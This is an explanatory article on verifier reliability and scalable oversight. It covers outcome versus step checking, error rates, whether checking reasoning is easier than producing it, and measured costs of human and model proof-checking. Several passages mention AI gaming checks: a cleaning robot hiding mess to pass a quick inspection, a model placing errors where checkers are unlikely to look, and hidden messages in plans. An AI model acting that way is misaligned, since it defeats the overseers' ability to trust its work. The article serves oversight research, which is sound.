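# Verifier reliability and the cost of checking model reasoning as limits on scalable oversight

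## What is a verifier, and why does oversight depend on one?

A verifier is any person, model or program that judges whether a piece of work is correct. A teacher marking a proof is one, and so is a script that compares an exam answer with the answer key. In AI research, the work usually comes from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and researchers call that model the generator.

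Supervising a model depends on verifiers because developers train its behavior rather than writing it line by line. In training they reward some outputs over others, and they can reward good outputs only if they have a way to tell which ones are good. People who use the model also need verifiers, because they have to decide which of its results to rely on.

That decision gets harder as models improve. According to Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, models take on harder tasks as AI progresses, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays the same. For example, a model may write an entire code base with subtle bugs anywhere in it, and people already miss many bugs in ordinary code.

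Verifiers differ in what they can judge. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses four kinds. The simplest requires the model's answer to match the reference answer exactly. Another, for mathematics, accepts any equivalent expression, such as 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2. For programming tasks, the verifier runs the model's program on a set of test cases and passes it if every test succeeds. The last is a small language model that takes the question, the reference answer and the generator's answer, and outputs yes or no. All four depend on an answer or a set of tests that somebody prepared beforehand. Nobody has prepared these for a new proof or new research, so the verifier has to judge the work itself.

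### What verifiers are for

One use of a verifier is to choose among candidate solutions. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a generator on grade-school problems, had it write 100 solutions to each, and marked every solution right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those marks. Given a new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times bigger.

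Researchers still use verifiers to choose among several attempts at a problem. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), a verifier picks among 32 attempts at Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. When the attempts include both right and wrong ones, it picks a wrong one 3.1% of the time, compared with 24.7% for taking the most common answer.

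Verifiers also supply the training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a score, and shifts toward outputs that score higher, so the scores in effect define what the model learns to do. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of scoring model for reinforcement learning and for picking the best of many samples. Training needs a great many verdicts. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Hard2Verify* that human experts cannot audit every attempt a model makes during training.

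Verifiers are also used to decide whether to accept a result, such as whether to merge code, believe a proof, or let an AI agent's action go ahead. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of trust, along with training and selection, as a reason for checking proofs.

A verifier can be good enough for one of these jobs and not for another. Choosing only requires ranking the candidates, so a verifier that scores everything too high may still rank the best one first. If all 100 candidates are wrong, though, the system still returns a wrong one. Accepting requires judging a single piece of work with nothing to compare it to. Training is probably the most demanding, because the generator adapts to whatever the verifier rewards, including work the verifier rewards by mistake.

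### Checking the answer and checking the steps

An outcome check looks at the final answer only. A step check looks at each intermediate step of the reasoning; researchers also call it process verification, and process supervision when it supplies the training signal. Take a small problem. A tank holds 64 liters and now contains 16, so what fraction of it is full? Suppose a model writes:

1. The fraction is 16/64.
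2. Cancel the 6 on top against the 6 on the bottom, which leaves 1/4.
3. The tank is one quarter full.

The answer, one quarter, is correct, but step 2 is invalid because it cancels the 6s in 16/64, which are digits, not factors. The valid step is to divide both numbers by 16. Cancelling the 3s in 13/39 the same way gives 1/9, when the true value is 1/3. An outcome check passes the solution because its answer matches the key, while a step check rejects it at step 2.

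Uesato and colleagues measured the two failures separately. Their final-answer error rate is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Their trace error rate is the share of right-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. They separated the two because it is easy to filter out wrong answers but much harder to filter out right answers reached by bad reasoning.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard test questions. The solutions came from three models that were at the frontier at the time. The researchers labeled 130 solutions as clean, 83 as having a wrong answer, and 24 as having a right answer but an error in the reasoning, which an outcome check would miss.

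Most of the errors were harmless, however. Eight were in side explorations or were repaired later in the solution, seven were in supplementary remarks, and seven were calculation slips too small to change the result. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. One of them was for a question that asked how many values of a certain physical quantity lie below 14. The solution relied on the values coming in identical pairs, but the two values in the relevant pair differ, at roughly 11.79 and 11.85. The count was still correct because both are below 14.

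On that evidence, an outcome check loses little, at least for ordinary mistakes that nobody is trying to hide. Its main weakness is that it needs a trustworthy answer to compare with. Yeadon and colleagues looked closely at 99 of the exam's questions and judged the official answer wrong or physically defective in 16. An outcome check also has nothing to compare in a proof, because the question already states the conclusion and every attempt, good or bad, ends with it.

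A step check avoids that difficulty but requires much more reading, and the checker can still reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) observe that research on oversight has mostly examined whether judges reach the right yes-or-no verdict, and much less often whether they find the actual flaw. The eight models that Yeadon and colleagues used as checkers, working without the reference answer, flagged 62% of the flawed solutions on average but named the correct first wrong step in only 26%.

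### Two kinds of error

A verifier can pass invalid work or reject valid work. The false acceptance rate is the share of invalid solutions that it passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of valid solutions that it rejects. Here are invented counts for a verifier that reads 1,000 solutions to hard problems, of which only 50 are valid:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
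| Valid solutions | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Invalid solutions | 95 | 855 | 950 |

The false rejection rate is 5/50, or 10%, and the false acceptance rate is 95/950, also 10%. Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is (45 + 855)/1,000, or 90%. A verifier that rejects everything unread is less useful, because it never accepts a valid solution, yet it scores 95% by being right about all 950 invalid ones. Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many of the accepted solutions are invalid. The verifier with 90% accuracy accepts 140 solutions, and 95 of them, about two thirds, are invalid.

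Valid work can be this rare. Pandit and colleagues had mathematicians grade 72 solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, to recent competition problems. Only four were correct throughout, so a verifier that rejected every solution would have agreed with the graders 94% of the time.

Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid work that the verifier accepts and the share of invalid work that it rejects:

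$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{false acceptance rate} + \text{false rejection rate}}{2}$$

The verifier in the table still gets 90%, while rejecting everything now earns 50%, no better than a coin toss. This is a clear improvement, but a single number still doesn't reveal whether a verifier accepts too much or rejects too much. In the physics study, a check that only compares final answers with the true ones scores 88.8%. It accepts every clean solution and catches 83 of the 107 flawed ones, but it misses all 24 flawed solutions that reach the right answer, which can't be seen from the average. DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the eight checkers in the same study, had the lowest false acceptance rate, about 3%, because it flagged nearly everything, and its false rejection rate was 92%. The weaker verifiers that Pandit and colleagues tested make the opposite error and mark almost every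 step as correct.

These errors are more commonly called false positives and false negatives, but those names are ambiguous because papers differ on which case counts as positive. Pandit and colleagues count valid work as positive, so a false negative is a good solution that the verifier rejected. For Naik and colleagues, a false negative is a flawed proof that the verifier accepted. The meanings of "false acceptance" and "false rejection" don't depend on which case counts as positive.

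### Three ways a check can fail

Sometimes the checker cannot judge the work at all. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes some tasks as "beyond human scale", including setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot take in enough to judge whether an AI system is handling such a task well. The results may show after some years, but that is very slow feedback to learn from.

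In other cases somebody could judge the work, but doing so would take too much time or money. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. Its developers would like to base its reward on how happy the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the robot learns from a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible, which it could pass by hiding the mess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) extends the point to very powerful future models: even if people can determine whether any given action is acceptable, doing so for every action will take too many resources.

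The checker's verdict can also be wrong. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) attributes some human mistakes to limited time, attention or care. Models can make stranger mistakes. Naik and colleagues found that a model repeated a proof's faulty reasoning in its own assessment and then endorsed it. With another proof, the model made up the missing justification itself and passed the work without mentioning the gap.

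These cases differ in how much a larger budget would help. It would solve the problem of price completely but do nothing for work that the checker cannot judge. It would sometimes help with wrong verdicts, but only if someone noticed them, and a wrong verdict looks exactly like a right one. The cases also overlap. People who cannot judge the work often give a verdict anyway, and a developer who cannot afford careful checking usually buys careless checking instead of none. Using a cheaper AI judge is a trade of this kind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that such judges can cover vastly more output but are less accurate than the expensive oversight they replace. From here on, the main subject is price, error, and the trade-off between them.

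### Where scalable oversight came from

Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI output that is too difficult or too plentiful for people to review unaided. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) likewise traces the problem to the complexity of what AI systems do and the cost of frequent human evaluation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which used the term early on, focused mostly on cost. Three proposals from 2018 shifted attention to difficulty.

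*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI agents argue over a question while a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. In iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current model and combines the answers. The model is then trained on the combined answers, and the process repeats with a somewhat better model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes training a reward model on human feedback and using it to train an agent. In the recursive version, agents trained this way help people evaluate the next agent's work.

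The evidence at the time was thin. The amplification experiments used five toy algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the human. The debate experiment used images of handwritten digits, with a simple classifier as the judge.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) studied how to tell whether scalable oversight methods work. They used a design called sandwiching, in which the model knows more about the task than the participants but less than a group of experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts grade the result at the end. In a first trial, existing answer keys replaced the experts, and participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than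 they did unaided. The full design needs experts who are better than the model, so it becomes harder to apply as models improve.

The 2018 proposals assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the correct behavior. Leike and colleagues stated this assumption formally.

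## Is checking reasoning easier or harder than producing it?

Leike sums up the assumption as evaluation being easier than generation, and illustrates it with the code base full of subtle bugs. If a second model points to a possible bug, a person can check whether it is real far more easily than they could have found it. Other researchers doubt that the principle holds in general. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different tasks. For example, confirming one bug takes much less work than confirming that the code has none.

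### The case that checking is easier

Solving a Sudoku means trying many numbers against many constraints, while checking a finished grid only requires confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit once. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives a more extreme example, in which someone multiplies two 1000-digit primes and asks someone else to recover them from the product. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on that difference.

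Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has a name for questions like these. A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence, called a witness, that a computer can check quickly. For a question $x$:

$$x \text{ has the answer yes} \iff \text{some } w \text{ with } |w| \le p(|x|) \text{ satisfies } V(x, w) = 1$$

Here $w$ is the witness and $V$ is a fast checking program. The polynomial $p$, such as $n^2$, keeps the witness from being vastly longer than the question. For example, NP includes the question of whether a Sudoku grid of any size has a solution, and the witness is a completed grid. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without a witness. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, some solutions are quick to check but no quick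 method can find them.

The definition covers only the case where a solution exists. A completed grid proves that a puzzle has a solution, but there may be no short proof that a puzzle has none.

For AI, the best-known version of the argument comes from Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is verifiable in this sense if it meets five conditions:

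- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds at most.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- The check can rank solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes and tests solutions, can keep trying indefinitely on such a problem because a program can measure every attempt.

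As evidence for the law, Wei notes that most benchmarks (standard tests of AI) are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei also notes that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, so AI's success on the popular ones is only weak evidence that verifiability was the reason for it. The law also concerns how easy a task is to check in absolute terms, and a task that is quick to check can be just as quick to do.

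Wei adds that preparation can make a task easier to check. Reading code to see whether it works is tedious, but good test cases make each check fast. An answer key does the same for competition mathematics. Someone still has to do the hard work once, in advance, and they can only do it if they can already solve the problem or state exactly what a solution must do.

Language models also find checking easier than producing, at least for facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce it. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognize them declined more slowly. One likely reason is that recognizing an answer takes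 a single true-or-false decision, whereas producing it requires getting a whole sequence of words right.

Recognition was also easier to corrupt in one respect. After the researchers changed the answer to a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models produced only the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. In the terms used earlier, their false acceptance rate rose. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this gap between recognizing and producing facts from the computational gap behind P and NP, and from an aesthetic gap, like recognizing great prose without being able to write it. A model's advantage in recognizing facts is therefore not much evidence about its ability to check a long argument.

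### Tasks that cost as much to check as to do

According to Wei, checking an answer can sometimes take as much work as producing it, or more. Confirming the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Understanding someone else's data-processing program well enough to know that it works can take as long as writing one. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

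In the simplest example, addition, the answer comes with no witness, so the obvious complete check is to do the sum again. Quicker checks miss some errors. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, consider a calculator that reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the right answer is 127. Checking only the last digit would expose a wrong answer of 138, but 137 passes because it also ends in 7. This check would catch about nine in ten wrong answers if their last digits were random, but it never catches a mistake in carrying a ten, which is a natural way to get sums wrong.

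Kawada and Kellis also found that models often don't apply checks they can do. In separate trials, they asked twelve models to judge a proposed answer and to solve the problem with that answer shown. On problems with logical constraints, models used 93 to 100% of the wrong answers that they correctly rejected when asked to judge them. So even where checking is easy, a system needs a way to make sure the verdict affects the result.

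### Wentworth's counterexamples

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the appeal to NP is close to circular. NP contains only questions whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easy elsewhere. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth gives a case where checking is harder. Writing a program that halts, or eventually stops, is trivial, since a program that prints one word will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide for every program whether it halts, as Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* explains. A program might search for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and stop when it finds one, so deciding whether it halts would also settle the conjecture.

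One commenter on Wentworth's post objects that the comparison is unfair because the producer can pick an easy case, while the checker must handle the worst one. The same would be true of making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Someone can make a 12-inch pile without measuring it, but a checker given a pile of 6.0000001 inches needs very precise instruments. Nobody would conclude from this that checking piles of sand is harder than making them.

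Another commenter offers a cleaner example. A semiprime is a number made by multiplying two primes, and anyone who has two primes can make one:

$$89 \times 97 = 8{,}633$$

Suppose a checker receives only the number 8,633 and has to confirm that it is a semiprime. If they try the primes in order, they don't find a factor until the 24th. With 1000-digit primes, as in Cook's example, this method is hopeless. Almost every number made by multiplying two such primes is hard to confirm as a semiprime.

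The author has an advantage here because they know the factors and the checker doesn't. If the author sends the factors with the number, the checker only has to multiply them and confirm that both are prime, which computers can do quickly even for 1000-digit numbers. One reply to Wentworth is that the checker can demand a proof and, if it is too hard to follow, ask for a clearer one. On this view, a program that halts for some obscure reason is bad work, since the author could have written one that obviously halts.

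A checker who asks for proof and rejects everything obscure will reject some valid work, and some true results may not have an easy proof. Asking for proof works best where a simple form is good enough. One commenter points out that most websites don't let users enter HTML, the code web pages are written in, because verifying that it is harmless is hard. These sites offer a simpler format instead, which has fewer features but makes the check manageable.

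Another, more mathematical reply in the discussion is that checking cannot be harder than solving, because the checker can ignore the author's evidence and solve the problem again. This assumes that the question is the same for both parties and that any sound method of proof is allowed. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove something similar about software. They compare finding true statements about a program with checking proposed statements, and ask only whether a computer can do each at all. The two problems are equivalent if the range of possible statements is finite, but finding is harder if the range is infinite.

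These results rebut the claim that checking reasoning can in principle be harder than producing it, but they don't help much with oversight. A checker can solve the problem again only if they are as capable as the author, so a person can't check a model this way on problems they couldn't solve themselves.

### One error or none

The commenter who used the sand example also argues, as Leike does, that it may be extremely hard to tell whether a piece of software has a security hole, but it is quite easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. AI systems could therefore look for the problems, and people could confirm what they find. The commenter had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that does something malicious. Once someone pointed out the trick, a layperson could usually recognize it quickly.

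Another reader objects that this doesn't lead to the conclusion people need. Suppose an AI system reports a bug in some code, people fix it, and the system reports the next one. Each report may be easy to confirm, but no number of confirmed bugs establishes that the code does exactly what people want.

The two claims have different logical forms. For an argument with steps numbered $i = 1, \dots, n$:

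$$\text{flawed: } \exists i \; (\text{step } i \text{ is invalid}) \qquad\qquad \text{sound: } \forall i \; (\text{step } i \text{ is valid})$$

The symbol $\exists$ means "for at least one" and $\forall$ means "for every". Philosophers of science see the same asymmetry in hypotheses like "all crows are black". Philosophy Now's *Corvid Captured* explains that a single white crow refutes this hypothesis, however somebody found the bird, but confirming the hypothesis means checking every crow or at least a large random sample. Programmers often quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's version, that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent, which Luu discusses in *Testing v. informal reasoning*.

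If a 200-step argument has one bad step and someone points it out, the checker only has to read that step and whatever it depends on. Without that help, a checker who reads 20 steps at random has a 90% chance of missing the bad one. Certifying the whole argument means reading all 200 steps, which is a lot of work, but all of them are written down.

Checking is much harder when the cases are not written down. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, far too many to try. A commenter on Wentworth's post gives the example of a plan that must not contain a hidden message. Seeing the plan doesn't make it easy to verify that it contains no such message.

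A proof can make a claim about infinitely many cases much easier to check, because it replaces the cases with a finite list of steps. "No even number above 2 is prime" covers infinitely many numbers, but the proof takes one line, since each of them is divisible by 2. The checker still has to confirm that every step is valid, but the number of steps no longer depends on the number of cases. Asking the author for a proof therefore helps the checker much more than asking for a list of bugs, provided the author can supply the proof.

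Even the easier claim, that a particular flaw exists, is only easy to confirm with the right evidence. An input that crashes a program is enough to confirm a bug. An objection such as "step 7 doesn't follow" may be harder to confirm, because the checker has to work out whether the author left something out or made a mistake. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* describes a related problem in bug-hunting with AI. Independent researchers found that AI that detects nearly every real bug also reports plausible-sounding vulnerabilities in correct code, and skilled people have to sort through the reports. For software, the checker can often avoid this problem by asking the critic to carry out the attack. A disputed step in an argument has no equivalent test unless the critic can find a counterexample.

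### What makes an argument expensive to check

A step is valid if some justification for it exists. The checker can simply read the justification if the author wrote it out, but has to find it if the author wrote "clearly" instead, so part of checking becomes producing. The semiprime is an extreme case, because leaving out its two prime factors makes a trivial check practically impossible. The checker may also fill the gap too generously, like the model that made up a missing justification and passed the proof.

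Longer arguments are harder to check as well as slower to read. A step near the end may rely on an assumption from the first page, and the author may have used the same symbol in two senses. A 200-step argument has 19,900 pairs of steps that could conflict. Most of them obviously don't, so nobody checks them all, but a careful reader still has to keep a lot of the argument in mind.

Unfamiliar definitions are a problem for checkers because authors choose which concepts to work with. A commenter under Wentworth's later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, notes that people producing something can stay within the part of a subject they understand, while people checking it may have to deal with things they don't. Definitions can also change what an argument proves. Suppose an author claims that every "stable" network recovers from failures, but defines "stable" in a way that quietly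 excludes networks that don't recover. Every step may be valid, but the argument doesn't prove the result the reader wanted.

The same discussion gives the example of a contractor who delivers a large piece of C code to a customer, who wants to know that it does what they asked and has no security holes. Tools exist to prove this, but the customer first has to express what they want in a formal language, which may be as much work as writing the code. Formal proofs can remove much of the labor of checking steps, but someone still has to judge whether the formal statement is the right one.

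Checking is harder when the author benefits from having the work accepted. An honest mistake may be somewhere obvious, but an author who wants to hide an error can put it where the checker is least likely to look, while the checker has to cover the whole argument. A commenter on the earlier post notes that ordinary code review relies on programmers meaning well, and on the knowledge that a company can fire or sue them if they don't. Neither is a safe assumption for a model whose training rewarded it for passing the check, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

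Some people argue that errors a careful checker would miss could be common without anyone noticing, so not having seen many is very weak evidence that they are rare. Others reply that some errors are harder to spot than others, so researchers can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to recognize. They can also look in software, where a successful attack eventually proves that a flaw exists. The second approach seems more useful because it gives people something to measure. The Underhanded C results are a start, but contest entries are not much like a long piece of research by a highly capable model.

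### Expensive, delayed and undefined checks

People use "hard to verify" for several different problems. The essay *benchmarking real work* separates tasks where the goal is unclear from tasks where the goal is clear but it is hard to check whether it was met. The second group also needs dividing, because some checks are hard for reasons that money doesn't fix.

With enough money and time, researchers can trace every statement in an essay to its source. Testing the bison-and-broccoli diet takes money too, but the main difficulty is delay, because hiring more doctors doesn't make ten years of health effects appear any sooner. An AI developer can still learn from such results, but only slowly, and the model that gave the advice may be obsolete by the time they arrive.

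A commenter in the discussion of Wentworth's later post gives the example of choosing the best refrigerator "according to my own long-term values". The commenter doesn't know how to write down what would make a refrigerator the best one, so the task is undefined. A mathematical proof wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell whether its assumptions about their values were correct.

In other cases the goal is clear but the information needed to check the work is missing. Suppose 100 people each make one part of a product, and the product fails. A worker may have no way to know whether their part was at fault. Similarly, a reader can look for signs of bad statistics in a medical paper, but often can't tell from the paper alone whether its result is true. In these cases the checker needs new evidence, such as a repeat of the experiment.

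Whether a task looks checkable can also depend on how capable the model attempting it is. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports asking 12 models from a three-year period to reproduce the same piece of research. The earliest models got so little right that a check could not have measured anything, and people might have concluded that the task was impossible to verify. Progress became measurable with better models. Some tasks that now seem impossible to grade may therefore become gradable as models improve.

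The main difficulty in checking a written mathematical proof is the amount of work it takes. The goal is definite, and if the author has left nothing out, everything the checker needs is on the page. Whether the theorem is important or the definitions are natural is much less well defined, and checking the steps won't settle either question.

### When each side is right

Wentworth believes this disagreement explains much of the difference between Wentworth's expectations about AI and those of Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind debate and iterated amplification. Wentworth guesses that Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally easy, so people can safely delegate a lot of work, including AI alignment research. Wentworth thinks the opposite, and argues that people who researched almost any object in their house in depth would find it bad in some way that they hadn't noticed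 but would have paid to fix.

This is a good argument that checking isn't easy, but a weaker argument that it's no easier than producing. A commenter points out that a buyer has far less time than the manufacturer and can still benefit from the purchase. Few people could build a better refrigerator in the hours it takes to compare several.

The consequences of a missed error matter more. Another participant in the earlier discussion argues that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. The reply is that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegation only needs a meaningful chance of catching bad work. That is reasonable for ordinary software bugs, which people can fix later, but much less reassuring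 if a single bad result could do irreversible harm.

Checking reasoning is likely to be easier than producing it when the author supplies a complete argument in terms the checker understands, the checker can reject obscure work, and missing an occasional error is acceptable. It is likely to be as hard or harder when the checker must judge any work submitted without knowing what the author knows, when nobody can list the cases that matter, or when the goal is unclear. A complete proof avoids most of these difficulties, but a competent person may still need days or months to read it.

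## What does checking cost in practice, and how often is it wrong?

The most detailed figures on human checking come from Hard2Verify, a benchmark by Pandit and colleagues. They had three leading models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) write step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from ten recent mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. Most of the problems are open-ended, so comparing final answers wouldn't be enough to tell whether a solution is right. The researchers kept 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in total, and 52 annotators marked every step as correct or incorrect. Of these annotators, 35 held a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field.

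### What an expert's verdict costs

On average, annotators spent 90 minutes grading a solution and another 63 minutes reviewing the grades over three rounds. The slowest solution took up to four hours. For the whole set:

$$200 \times (90 + 63) \text{ minutes} = 30{,}600 \text{ minutes} = 510 \text{ hours}$$

That comes to about 2.5 hours per solution, or 16 minutes per step. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed up to 15 minutes to write a solution, so checking took at least ten times as long as writing.

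The ratio of ten compares human labor with machine time and includes the review rounds; without them it is six. It reflects how fast models are more than how hard checking is. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad get four and a half hours for three problems, or 90 minutes each, which is also the average time for one round of grading. So an expert needs about as long to grade a solution as a very strong student gets to find one. Still, anyone who wants people to check what models write will face the ratio of ten, and it will grow if models get faster.

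The annotators spent some of this time on work that the models had left undone. If a solution used a known theorem, they had to confirm that all of the theorem's conditions held. If it claimed that a second case was similar to the first, they had to check whether it was. But they had the official solution to each problem, and they could use mathematical software, the internet and language models. A checker of new research has no official solution, so 2.5 hours is probably a low estimate for checking research of similar length and difficulty.

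The review rounds are needed because single experts often disagree. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two experts grade 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad on a scale from 0 to 7. Even with a marking scheme, the experts gave the same grade only 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. Ospanov and colleagues also cite an agreement rate of about 90% for competitions where graders only pass or fail a solution.

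People do worse when they have to name the flaw. In one test by Recchia and colleagues, a clinician read flawed answers to medical questions and identified the error in 34% of them, while the best model identified it in 80%. In another, arguments about computer programs reached the right verdict for bad reasons. Human experts found the problem in 26% of these arguments and the best model in 40%. The low human scores partly reflect disagreement about what the error was. The researchers also note that several clinicians working together might have done better than the single one, but that would multiply the cost.

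### When a model does the checking

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) measured how much compute a model needs to check its own solutions. The model acted as a generative verifier, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It checked each solution several times from scratch, and the system averaged the verdicts and returned the solution with the highest average.

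A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, or word fragment, that it writes. Suppose a solution takes $T_S$ tokens and a check takes $T_V$. Writing $S$ solutions and checking each of them $V$ times then takes $S\,T_S + S\,V\,T_V$ tokens. If the cost of one solution is the unit, the total is:

$$C(S, V) = S(1 + \lambda V), \qquad \lambda = \frac{T_V}{T_S}$$

A check is often longer than the solution, because the verifier works through several steps before deciding. Singhi and colleagues therefore set $\lambda$, the ratio of a check's length to a solution's, to 2 for the verifiers they trained. At that ratio, generating one solution and checking it 32 times takes $1 + 2 \times 32 = 65$ times as much compute as generating it alone.

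The same 65 units could instead produce 65 unchecked solutions, from which a system could return the most common final answer, a method called majority voting. Earlier comparisons gave both methods the same number of solutions and ignored the compute used for checks, which made verification look efficient. In that kind of comparison, verification with 32 checks per solution matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Once Singhi and colleagues counted the checks, verification needed 8 times as much compute to match majority voting and 128 times as much to beat it by 3.8%.

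The same pattern appeared with other models and tasks. MATH and AIME contain school competition problems, and AIME's are much harder. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model and task | Compute needed to match majority voting | Compute used for the reported gain | Gain over majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | 256 times | almost double |
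| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, GPQA | not given | 256 times | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |

Verification is worthwhile when the compute budget is large and the problems are hard. Majority voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions on MATH. It also fails whenever most attempts make the same mistake, while a good verifier can pick out a rare correct solution. On the hardest MATH problems, verification produced relative improvements of up to 30%. QwQ-32B, the only one of these models trained to reason at length before answering, needed the smallest multiples of compute.

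A developer who uses a verifier has to divide compute between generating solutions and checking them. Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of checks per solution as $C^{0.39}$, where $C$ is total compute. With ten times the compute, the best split would therefore have about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many checks on each. A verifier trained for the job needed up to 16 times less compute than an untrained one to reach the same result.

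These multiples are a poor guide to the cost of oversight, for two reasons. First, majority voting needs final answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for proofs, and it only chooses among attempts, so it can't decide whether to accept a particular piece of work. Second, nobody has to run 32 checks. A single check adds one or two units to the cost of the solution, depending on $\lambda$, so machine checking may only double or triple the total. If a single machine verdict is reliable enough, this is a serious objection to the idea that checking costs too much.

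### How often model verifiers are wrong

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers against their expert annotators' labels. GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on individual steps and 89.7% on whole solutions. A whole solution counted as correct only if every step was correct, which was true of 42 of the 200. GPT-5 passed 36 of those 42 and 10 of the 158 flawed ones. It therefore matched the annotators' verdicts on 92% of solutions, close to the agreement rate that Ospanov and colleagues cite for human graders, but more than one in five of the solutions it passed were flawed.

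GPT-5 missed 21% of the wrong steps but only 6% of the flawed solutions. The grading rules explain much of this gap. A step that relies on an earlier mistake also counts as wrong, so the flawed solutions contained about five wrong steps each. A verifier rejected the solution if it flagged any one of them. Identifying the first wrong step was much harder, and GPT-5 did so correctly for 63% of the flawed solutions.

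| Verifier | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Flawed solutions where it named the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 9% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 12% | 20% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2% | 41% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2% | 80% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 84% | 1% |

Verifiers lower in the table accept more of the flawed solutions. Llama 3.3 70B marked 98% of correct steps as correct, but it also marked 90% of incorrect steps as correct. Pandit and colleagues examined the errors that a somewhat stronger verifier had missed and found that most were claims with too little support. For example, one solution proved a statement for a single input and then used it for all inputs, and another left out a case in a proof by cases.

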